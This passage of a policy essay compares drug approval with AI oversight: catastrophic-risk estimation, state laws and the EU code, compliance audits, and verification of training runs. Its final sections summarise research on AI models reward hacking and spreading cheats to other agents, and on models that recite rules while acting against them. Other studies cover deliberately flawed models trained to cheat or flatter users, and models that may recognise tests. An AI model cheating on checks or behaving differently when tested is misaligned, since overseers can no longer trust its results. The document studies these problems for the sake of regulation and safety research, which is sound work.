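The hardest condition to meet concerns the harms themselves. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades. They can detect it with a blood test, count cases and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter's draft uses a simple model from insurance to show why this matters:

**Total harm = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N**

Here *N* is the number of harmful events in a period and each *Y* is the cost of one event. If the costs don't depend on how many events there are, the expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in two of every 10,000 patients a year and each case costs $1 million. The expected cost is $200 per patient per year, and a regulator can estimate both the rate of liver failure and the cost per case from patients' records.

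Suppose that an AI model could take over a country's power grid and cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year if the chance of this is one in a thousand each year, but only $1 million a year if the chance is one in a million. Because the event has never happened, regulators have no past cases to help them choose between these estimates, yet their decision on whether to approve the model could depend on which one they use.

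The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks from uncertainties, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell warn that for frontier AI, even the list of possible events may be incomplete. Testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. For example, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

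Carpenter's draft proposes "speculative pathology", in which experts, perhaps with the help of AI models, write detailed accounts of disasters that haven't happened. Military planners already do something similar in war games. The method could easily lead to excessive restrictions, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to justify banning anything. Carpenter therefore argues that a scenario ending in the destruction of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest response, and that planners should also consider how people would react.

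Another limitation of using trials to approve AI models is that they count harm only to participants. This is reasonable for most drugs, but the Cutter vaccine was an exception, since most of the recorded polio cases linked to it were among people who had never received it. If a model can break into computers, nearly all the victims could be people who had never used it. They could also live in countries whose governments had refused to approve it, so common international rules would matter more for AI than they do for drugs.

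Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't regard these obstacles as permanent. American drug law began in 1906 and at first gave regulators no power to block new medicines, and the modern system developed alongside pharmacology and statistics. Registering models and reporting incidents could similarly teach AI regulators what to measure. But they acknowledge that society might not recover from the worst events, which is the weakness of this gradual approach. Congress could learn from the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster because it ended within weeks.

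### Two designs for an approval system

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the comparison with the FDA explicit in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. Carpenter quotes the report's recommendation that regulators have "strong powers to investigate and require evidence generation" from both developers and the companies that deploy their models. Deployers see what happens when people use a model, so they could provide outcome evidence, such as records of actual harm, but only after the model is in use.

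*Certified Safe* borrows more from the way American regulators certify aircraft. Any developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need the regulator's permission before starting:

| Stage | What the developer supplies | Nearest equivalent for drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its abilities, and safety and security measures for the regulator to verify | Factory inspection, for the measures |
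| During training | A plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement on the regulator's list | Trial protocol |
| After training | The results of those experiments | Laboratory tests, or a trial with a surrogate endpoint |
| After release | Continued safety and security measures | Factory inspection |

Half of this is conformity checking. The experiments are different because they examine the finished model and the developer can fail them. They count as outcome evidence only if good results predict that the model will do little harm in use. Until someone shows this, the results are unvalidated surrogates, like the extra heartbeats in the arrhythmia trials.

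Two of the main difficulties the proposal lists are writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them. It calls for agencies, companies and researchers to start on better evaluations at once. It compares AI today to the period just before Elixir Sulfanilamide, when companies decided for themselves what to test. The comparison is partly fair, but chemists in 1937 already knew how to test for toxicity, so a law requiring Massengill to do so would have had an immediate effect. Before a law could make AI developers prove their models safe, somebody would have to work out what the proof should consist of.

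The success of aircraft certification is also easier to measure, because flights are numerous and accidents are highly visible. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

A staged release could make AI testing more like a clinical trial, because the June order's "trusted partners" would use a model before everyone else, a little like volunteers in early drug trials. But nobody would assign the model to partners at random, and there would be no comparison group. Even a year without trouble among a dozen careful companies would be weak evidence about what criminals could do with the same model.

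### Objections and replies

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its risks against its benefits for that use, so it can accept side effects in a cancer drug that would be intolerable in a headache pill. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, so a regulator has no single benefit to weigh. Hassett and Hinton limited the decision to safety, which avoids this problem only if the regulator can say how much danger is acceptable.

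Supporters can answer that a regulator need not judge every use. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator set requirements for the model and issue a card stating the conditions of legal deployment. This would work better for a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, than for harms that depend on how millions of people use a chatbot. Drug approval doesn't fully control use either, as the wide prescribing of encainide and flecainide showed, though patients needed a doctor's prescription to get those drugs.

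A more practical objection is that drug trials take years, while a model may be out of date within months. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on the experiments while the model is still training, so that testing can begin as soon as training ends. This helps with tests that take days or weeks, but not with harms that take longer to appear. A 30-day review, for example, would have missed the blood disorder in Eprex patients.

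Sacks's main argument against an FDA for AI was the delay it would cause. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in June, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If so, a 90-day review would equal a third to a half of that lead, which explains why he called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" in a post quoted by MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The White House's science office added that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

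But delaying a release doesn't delay research by the same amount, since the developer can keep training its next model. Testing may be a larger burden than delay, and Carpenter and Ezell say it accounts for most of the expense of drug approval. Delay can also have benefits. While Anthropic held Mythos back from the public, it helped affected companies repair the flaws the model had found. Anyone who shares Hinton's guess about the next year or two will also value time to prepare more highly.

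A final objection is that approval at the point of sale can come too late. A failed drug left on a shelf harms nobody, but a finished model can do damage before its developer sells it, if thieves copy the weights or the developer's own staff use it carelessly. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should have to approve large training runs, and *Certified Safe* argues that they should. But at that stage there is no model to test, so the regulator can check the developer's security and read its forecasts but can't ask for outcome evidence. The earlier the decision comes, the more an approval system has to rely on the same kind of check as a factory inspection.

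## Checking that AI developers followed their safety procedures

Laws in three American states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is easier to check than the proof of safety that Hinton wants. The European Union's code of practice goes further, but it too leaves most of the judgement about safety to the developer.

### California's SB 53

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that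 risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't specify how likely such an incident has to be before a developer must hold a model back, or how well safeguards have to work. A developer could therefore comply by describing weak safeguards accurately and using them as described.

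When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. If it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

Incident reports are the part of SB 53 most likely to produce evidence about outcomes, but the law defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or one of the catastrophes above. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report most other near misses, so the state may learn little until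 something has gone badly wrong.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, including whether the practices are effective. On this account, the law is partly a way to collect the information legislators would need to write better rules.

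Critics doubt that the state can check much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required audits.

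The critics are right that the text creates no inspectors and requires no audit. It does protect employees who report violations, and the Ranbaxy case shows how much one insider can reveal. But companies may redact the documents they publish, and outsiders have no routine way to compare those documents with what staff did. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

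The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we may consult outside experts" instead of "we will consult outside experts before release" can skip the consultation without breaking its framework. Companies can also change a promise, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

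New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses SB 53's language on frameworks. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains how the two laws differ. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules. Repeat violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. Wiley does not list a duty to hire an auditor among the law's requirements.

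The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law of this kind to require an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and a summary.

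An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail about the audit. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor also checks whether the company has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority, much as a drug inspector looks at a factory's quality unit.

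An auditor under the Illinois law could find that a company ignored its own rule on when to test a model, but isn't required to judge whether the rule was any good. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming companies' compliance "with their own standards".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) puts more weight on results. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although it says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories must write a framework that defines measurable levels of risk and explains which risks are acceptable. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must test each model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and allow a safety margin in case the tests missed something. They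 may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. They must also say what would make that judgement invalid, and keep monitoring the model after release.

At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory to the code must assess both the "adequacy" of its framework, meaning whether the procedures suit the risks, and its "adherence" to them. The company makes both assessments itself. American state laws tend not to distinguish between adequacy and adherence. The code also states that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and it lets companies use other methods if they can show that the outcomes are equal or better. GMP inspectors need such a clause less, because engineers have known for decades what temperature a steriliser must reach.

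According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model unless the company has shown it to be as safe as an existing one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying law by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls.

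| Rule | Duties about conduct | Duties about results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Write, publish and follow a framework; assess risks | Publish summaries of assessment results; report serious incidents | None required |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | None required, though a state office receives reports |
| Illinois law | Much the same, plus hiring an auditor | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
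| EU code | Write and follow a framework; test and monitor models | Keep risks acceptable by the company's own criteria; report serious incidents | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office |

The three state laws make companies reveal some results but set no pass mark. The EU code requires each company to set its own pass mark, which stands unless the AI Office challenges it.

### Private reviewers and auditors

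Companies can also invite outsiders to check them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which an independent firm assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. It distinguishes these from "adequacy reviews", which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

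A review can vary enormously in depth. Homewood and colleagues sketch a range of approaches, of which these are the two ends:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with specialists |
| Evidence | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Read the framework as it stands | Turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
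| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company falls short | Nothing has to wait | Some development or release decisions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months |

A company could commission the minimalist version, fail it and truthfully announce that it had undergone an independent review. The comprehensive version is closer to a GMP inspection.

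Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, the first term in the formula for the gain from checking. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told their managers. The evidence comes from other industries, so the size of the effect at an AI developer is a guess. Staff may also keep quiet, particularly if a delayed release would cost them money.

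Vague promises are harder to check. In their first frameworks, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative", and Anthropic said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with that second statement whether or not it sought the input. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditional commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain step if a test gives a certain result. Reviewers and courts can check whether the company kept such a promise.

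It is also not obvious who should do the checking. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but have little experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never run such a review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. The researchers suggest that the two groups work together. They also warn that reviewers who want to keep a large client may be too lenient, and that giving outsiders access creates security risks. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

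*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. An auditor could therefore report that a company had followed its framework but that the framework was worse than its competitors'. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including unreleased models that its staff use.

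Checking a company's procedures against best practice is better than checking adherence alone, but it only compares the company with others, and all of them could be wrong. In 1955 the polio vaccine manufacturers all relied on the same mistaken theory of how formaldehyde inactivates the virus. An auditor who compared Cutter with the rest of the industry might have noticed that it had more trouble than the others, but not that every manufacturer's tests were too small.

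Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers should place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers. They say the leading companies should soon reach level 2, where auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

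Ranbaxy's false stability reports would probably have passed a low-level audit, because they showed the right tests on the right dates. A higher audit level means the auditor can be more certain of the findings, but it doesn't mean the company is safer. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed a procedure, even if the procedure was ineffective.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks for AI. A yearly report like the one Illinois requires could describe a model that the company has since replaced several times.

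In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and didn't specify which model abilities would make the company pause development.

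These scores measure how closely a document resembles good risk management elsewhere, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's models are dangerous. But the scores do show that a clean compliance review might mean little, because a company could keep every promise in a framework that omits the most important ones.

### Verifying a training run in another country

In an agreement between rival governments, the inspected party may be a state with the means and motive to hide things. Drug regulators can rely on one another's inspections partly because they seldom have to worry about this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to verify what a country says about its declared large-scale computing and make sure that it isn't doing more in secret.

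The paper describes six layers of verification that states could eventually build: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each could in principle detect cheating on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the amount of assurance depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more research.

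Suppose that a government has declared one training run and inspectors want to verify it. The developer first puts its training code, its data and saved copies of the model's weights through a hash function, a widely used tool that turns any file into a short string of characters, and gives the strings to the inspectors. Changing even one letter of a file produces a completely different string, so the developer can't substitute other data later without being detected. If the inspectors later hash the files and get the same strings, they know that the files are unchanged, but not that the developer used that code and data to train the model.

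Inspectors can repeat part of the training to test whether the developer trained the model as declared. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. An inspector picks a random stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the declared training from the first and checks whether it leads to the second.

Repeating only some stretches of a run has the same sampling problem as the test bottles at Devonport. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer used undeclared data in 20 of them, repeating 50 random stretches will catch it about 64% of the time, and repeating 150 will catch it about 96%. If the undeclared data went into a single stretch, repeating 150 random stretches will catch it only 15% of the time.

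The repeats also take a lot of computing. On a computing cluster with a hundredth of the developer's power, repeating 15% of a 90-day run would take more than three and a half years. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter stretches, repeating 150 of them would take about two weeks and would still catch a developer who cheated in 2% of stretches about 95% of the time. But the developer would then have to store a hundred times as many copies of a very large file.

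Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so even an honest repeat can produce slightly different weights. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop methods for detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat. Both governments also need to trust the data centre where the repeats take place, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

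A successful repeat confirms which code and data produced the model, but somebody still has to check them for anything the agreement forbids. Inspectors could read code today in a secure room at the developer's site. Scher and Thiergart stress that such physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But the data for a frontier model can contain trillions of words, so people could read only a tiny sample and would need software to search the rest.

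Inspectors must also rule out further, undeclared training. A developer can keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors can compare it with the data centre's total capacity. For example, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors account for 95% of that, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain. That is too little to repeat the whole training run but could be more than enough to change the finished model's behaviour, which usually takes far less computing than training the model.

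Finally, inspectors need to know that the developer ran the stated evaluation on the stated model. A developer could submit a weaker or more docile version for testing. To prevent this, both sides could agree on the test software and run it in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a chip that keeps the weights secret from the inspectors and can prove which program it ran. Inspectors would then compare hashes of the tested weights and the weights in use. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper predicts that basic versions of this system will be available soon but says current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

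| Step | Available now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to code, data and weights | Hash functions | Proof that the developer used these files in training |
| Repeat part of the training | The basic method | Data centres that both sides trust; defences against faked runs |
| Read the code and data | On-site reading and staff interviews | Reliable searches of huge datasets that don't expose secrets |
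| Account for all computing | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Tamper-proof monitoring of what the chips do |
| Match the evaluation to the model | Early forms of secure computing | Chips that can resist attack by a state |

MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart did this work, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has strong reasons to want verification to succeed. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of research, though some agreements could rely on inspections almost immediately.

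Baker and colleagues also say that their methods verify compliance with technical rules, and that somebody else has to show that the rules serve their purpose. The same limit applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might allow a dangerous system only after international approval of its safety case. But they focus on the amount of computing used in training, because the field's understanding of AI safety is too "underdeveloped" to make safety cases easy to discuss. Even if inspectors could verify that a developer had followed its safety case exactly, somebody would still have to judge whether the safety case was sound.

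### One safety-training step and one test

A hypothetical agreement illustrates how far verification would go. After a frontier model's main training, its developer must carry out a "refusal step", training the model on 50,000 agreed examples of refusing requests for help with biological weapons. The developer must then test the model on 1,000 new requests of the same kind, and may release it only if it gives dangerous help in response to ten or fewer.

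Assume that engineers have solved all the problems above and that a developer passes every check. An inspector could then confirm that:

- The developer used all 50,000 examples, unaltered, with the agreed settings.
- Repeating the refusal step from the checkpoint before it produces the checkpoint after it.
- Nobody trained the model further between the refusal step and the test.
- The developer used the agreed requests and scoring rules, and the model gave dangerous help four times.
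- The model on sale has the same weights as the one that passed.

The inspector would learn a great deal about a rival's AI model from this test, but not whether the model would help somebody who worded a request unusually or spread it over twenty innocent-looking questions. The model might have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Someone who stole the weights might be able to undo the refusal step with a little more training. The test also does not cover other dangers, such as hacking. Most importantly, the inspector would not know whether models that pass lead to fewer attacks than models that fail.

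Even if the model had given no dangerous help in 1,000 random attempts, its true failure rate on ordinary requests could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. But people who want a weapon don't make requests at random. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it.

The inspector also needs to see the results of failed tests. If a model actually gives dangerous help 1.5% of the time and the agreement allows 1%, it has roughly a 12% chance of passing a single test by luck. A developer that ran ten independent tests and submitted only the best result would pass about 70% of the time. The polio vaccine manufacturers sent officials records only of the lots they wanted to sell, and an agreement that let AI developers do the same would hide failures from inspectors in a similar way.

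Nearly every item that the inspector checks has a counterpart in the batch record of a medicine:

| Batch record | The model's record | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and weight of each ingredient | Hashes of the starting weights, code and 50,000 examples | Chemists can set limits for many impurities, but nobody can yet do so for training data |
| Mixing times, temperatures and other settings | Training log and repeated stretches | Process validation shows which settings matter for a drug; the agreement has no equivalent |
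| Signatures of the operator and a second checker | Names of the responsible staff and the inspector's own repeat | The AI check can be stronger, because the inspector can redo the step |
| Release tests against the specification | Score on the 1,000 requests | Trials connect a drug's specification to patients' health; nothing connects this score to attacks |
| Failed tests and departures from instructions | Abandoned versions and repeated tests | Both are useful only if complete |
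| Batch number | Hash of the released weights | The hash is stronger, because a computer can check that every copy is identical |
| Stored sample | Stored copy of the weights | The copy is stronger, because testing doesn't use it up |

The conformity check on a model could therefore be better than the one on a medicine in several ways. At Devonport, the bottles that staff tested were sterile, but others from the same load were not. Copies of a model are identical, so the result of testing one applies to all of them. The variation comes from how people use the model, which a manufacturing record can't include.

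The stored copy could be especially valuable because, if researchers invent a better test in five years, they could run it on every old model and find out whether the ones that passed the 1,000 requests were safer than the ones that failed. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep the weights.

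## Testing whether AI safety procedures work

An inspector who verifies a refusal step doesn't learn whether the step makes models less dangerous. The test results that developers publish with a new model help to show whether that model is safe, but not whether a particular procedure made it safer. The model might have behaved just as well without the procedure, like a patient who would have recovered without the drug. To find out whether a procedure works, researchers have to compare models that went through it with similar models that didn't.

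### What a trial of a safety procedure would involve

In such a trial, models take the place of patients. Researchers start with copies of the same partly trained model. They apply the procedure to some copies and give the others an equal amount of irrelevant training as a placebo, then treat every copy alike. They decide in advance which behaviour to count, and whoever scores the results doesn't know which copies had the procedure. Unlike patients, the copies start out identical, so researchers can in effect test both the procedure and the placebo on the same model.

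Frontier models are so expensive to train that no developer is likely to train twenty of them to test one safety step. Public experiments therefore use smaller models or change how finished models work.

It is also easy to mistake the number of test requests for the sample size, which is like counting 10,000 blood tests on one patient as 10,000 patients. Suppose a developer trains one model with a procedure and one without, sends each 10,000 test requests, and gets harmful answers to 0.5% of requests from the first and 1% from the second. The difference between those two models is far too large to be chance. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. If a different order would shift the rate by half a point anyway, the developer has learned almost nothing about the procedure.

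Experiments of this kind exist, but the ones described here measure behaviour in tests, not harm to people. They are comparable to small drug trials with surrogate endpoints.

### Teaching a model principles before tasks

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet. One proposed solution is alignment midtraining, in which the developer trains a model on many documents about how a well-behaved AI acts and why, before training it on examples of particular tasks. This is meant to help the model behave well in situations nobody demonstrated.

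*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world of trading ships, so that nothing a model had learned earlier could affect the results. The model is given a trade route and five ships, and chooses which ship to send. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. Control models got the same amount of unrelated text.

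All the models then had the same general training and 8,192 examples of the task. In each example, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples gave no clue about which motive to follow. Finally, the researchers tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted. In another version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive to the one in the documents. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, gave these results:

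| Motive in the documents | Task examples | Choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All neutral | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All neutral | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Midtraining clearly had an effect, but 164 short contrary examples were enough to undo it, even though the midtraining documents contained 190 million tokens (words or parts of words). In a developer's real training data, 2% of the examples could easily reward the wrong thing.

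Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the problem. In conversation, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time recited and endorsed its rules about as often as the model that followed it 13% of the time, so their answers were a poor surrogate for their choices. Baines and colleagues compare this with Hacker-Opus, a model that other researchers trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get a reward but looked normal in chat-based tests.

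The researchers also checked whether midtraining helps models follow rules that the task examples leave out. The examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The control models, which had no midtraining, fully learned the five demonstrated rules.

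The gain from midtraining also depended on the method of later training. In another model, it shrank from 34% to 8% when the researchers replaced worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

Baines and colleagues warn that they relied on public descriptions of midtraining, which may not match what frontier developers do. The training they did after midtraining was also much shorter than a commercial model's. They conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to say midtraining solves the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

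### Rejecting a cheat that other agents have seen

Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and often work in teams. Agents sometimes cheat to pass an automated check, which researchers call reward hacking. An obvious precaution is to review each agent's work and reject any work that cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models to test how well rejection works. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, as investigators do for drug trials.

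Agents shared a record of their team's submissions. When Vaid told them that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any teammates' submissions to copy. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

To isolate the effect of rejection, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

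A developer could therefore follow this safety procedure perfectly and still have cheating spread. The logs might record that a reviewer rejected every cheat, even as the cheating spread from the rejected work. Vaid's results suggest that the team should also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though that would need its own test.

There were only six models, so the results are less general than the number of agents makes them look. Telling agents that only visible tests count may also have encouraged cheating, so the rates could be lower under stricter instructions. The comparison between labels is stronger evidence than any single rate, because only the label changed.

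### Models with deliberate flaws

Medical researchers need patients with a disease to test a cure for it. Similarly, AI researchers sometimes test a safety procedure on a "model organism", a model they have deliberately given a flaw, to see whether the procedure removes the flaw.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this with four kinds of flawed model. Consistency training teaches a model to behave uniformly, for example by giving the same answer when a question is reworded. For each flaw, the researchers defined a set of test prompts and a rule for deciding whether an answer showed the flaw, so they could measure whether consistency training made the flaw more or less common.

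One model learned to agree with users. Its training examples were all conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The researchers then counted how often the model agreed when users gave wrong answers, such as 8 for the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6). Another model learned five ways to cheat on unimportant tasks, including writing code that works only for the test cases and picking a lenient grader. A third learned to link the word "ambiance" in reviews with certain ratings.

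As the paper's title states, consistency training can entrench such flaws. A plausible reason is that if a model already misbehaves most of the time, making it more consistent removes the occasions when it behaves well. Strictly enforcing this procedure could therefore do harm. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary safety training, which can make harmful behaviour more or less likely during later reinforcement learning, depending on how researchers design the tasks.

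These experiments have some of the advantages of animal studies. The researchers know what is wrong with the model, can leave some copies untreated, and can provoke behaviour they would never risk in a product. Trying four different flaws is a little like using several species. But while the animals in the anthrax studies had the actual disease, these models got their flaws from small sets of examples that researchers wrote for the purpose. Flaws that arise unnoticed during ordinary training may respond differently to treatment.

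How researchers make the flawed model also affects what they find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a study of methods for reading a model's internal workings, in which Szablewski and colleagues found that results from flawed models depend "strongly and unpredictably" on the training recipe. An animal study would have the same weakness if its result changed with the breeder who supplied the rabbits. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking each flawed model before using it, including whether its internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

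Until such checks are common, success in a flawed model is a reason to test a procedure further, much like a promising early result in animals. Failure is more informative. If a procedure entrenches a simple flaw that researchers understand, developers should hesitate to rely on it for flaws that are poorly understood.

### What a clean test result proves

Most published safety results concern a single model. A developer sends the model hundreds of dangerous requests and reports how many it answered, which is sometimes none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much such a test can show when the model answers none of the requests.

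Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is:

**Chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ**

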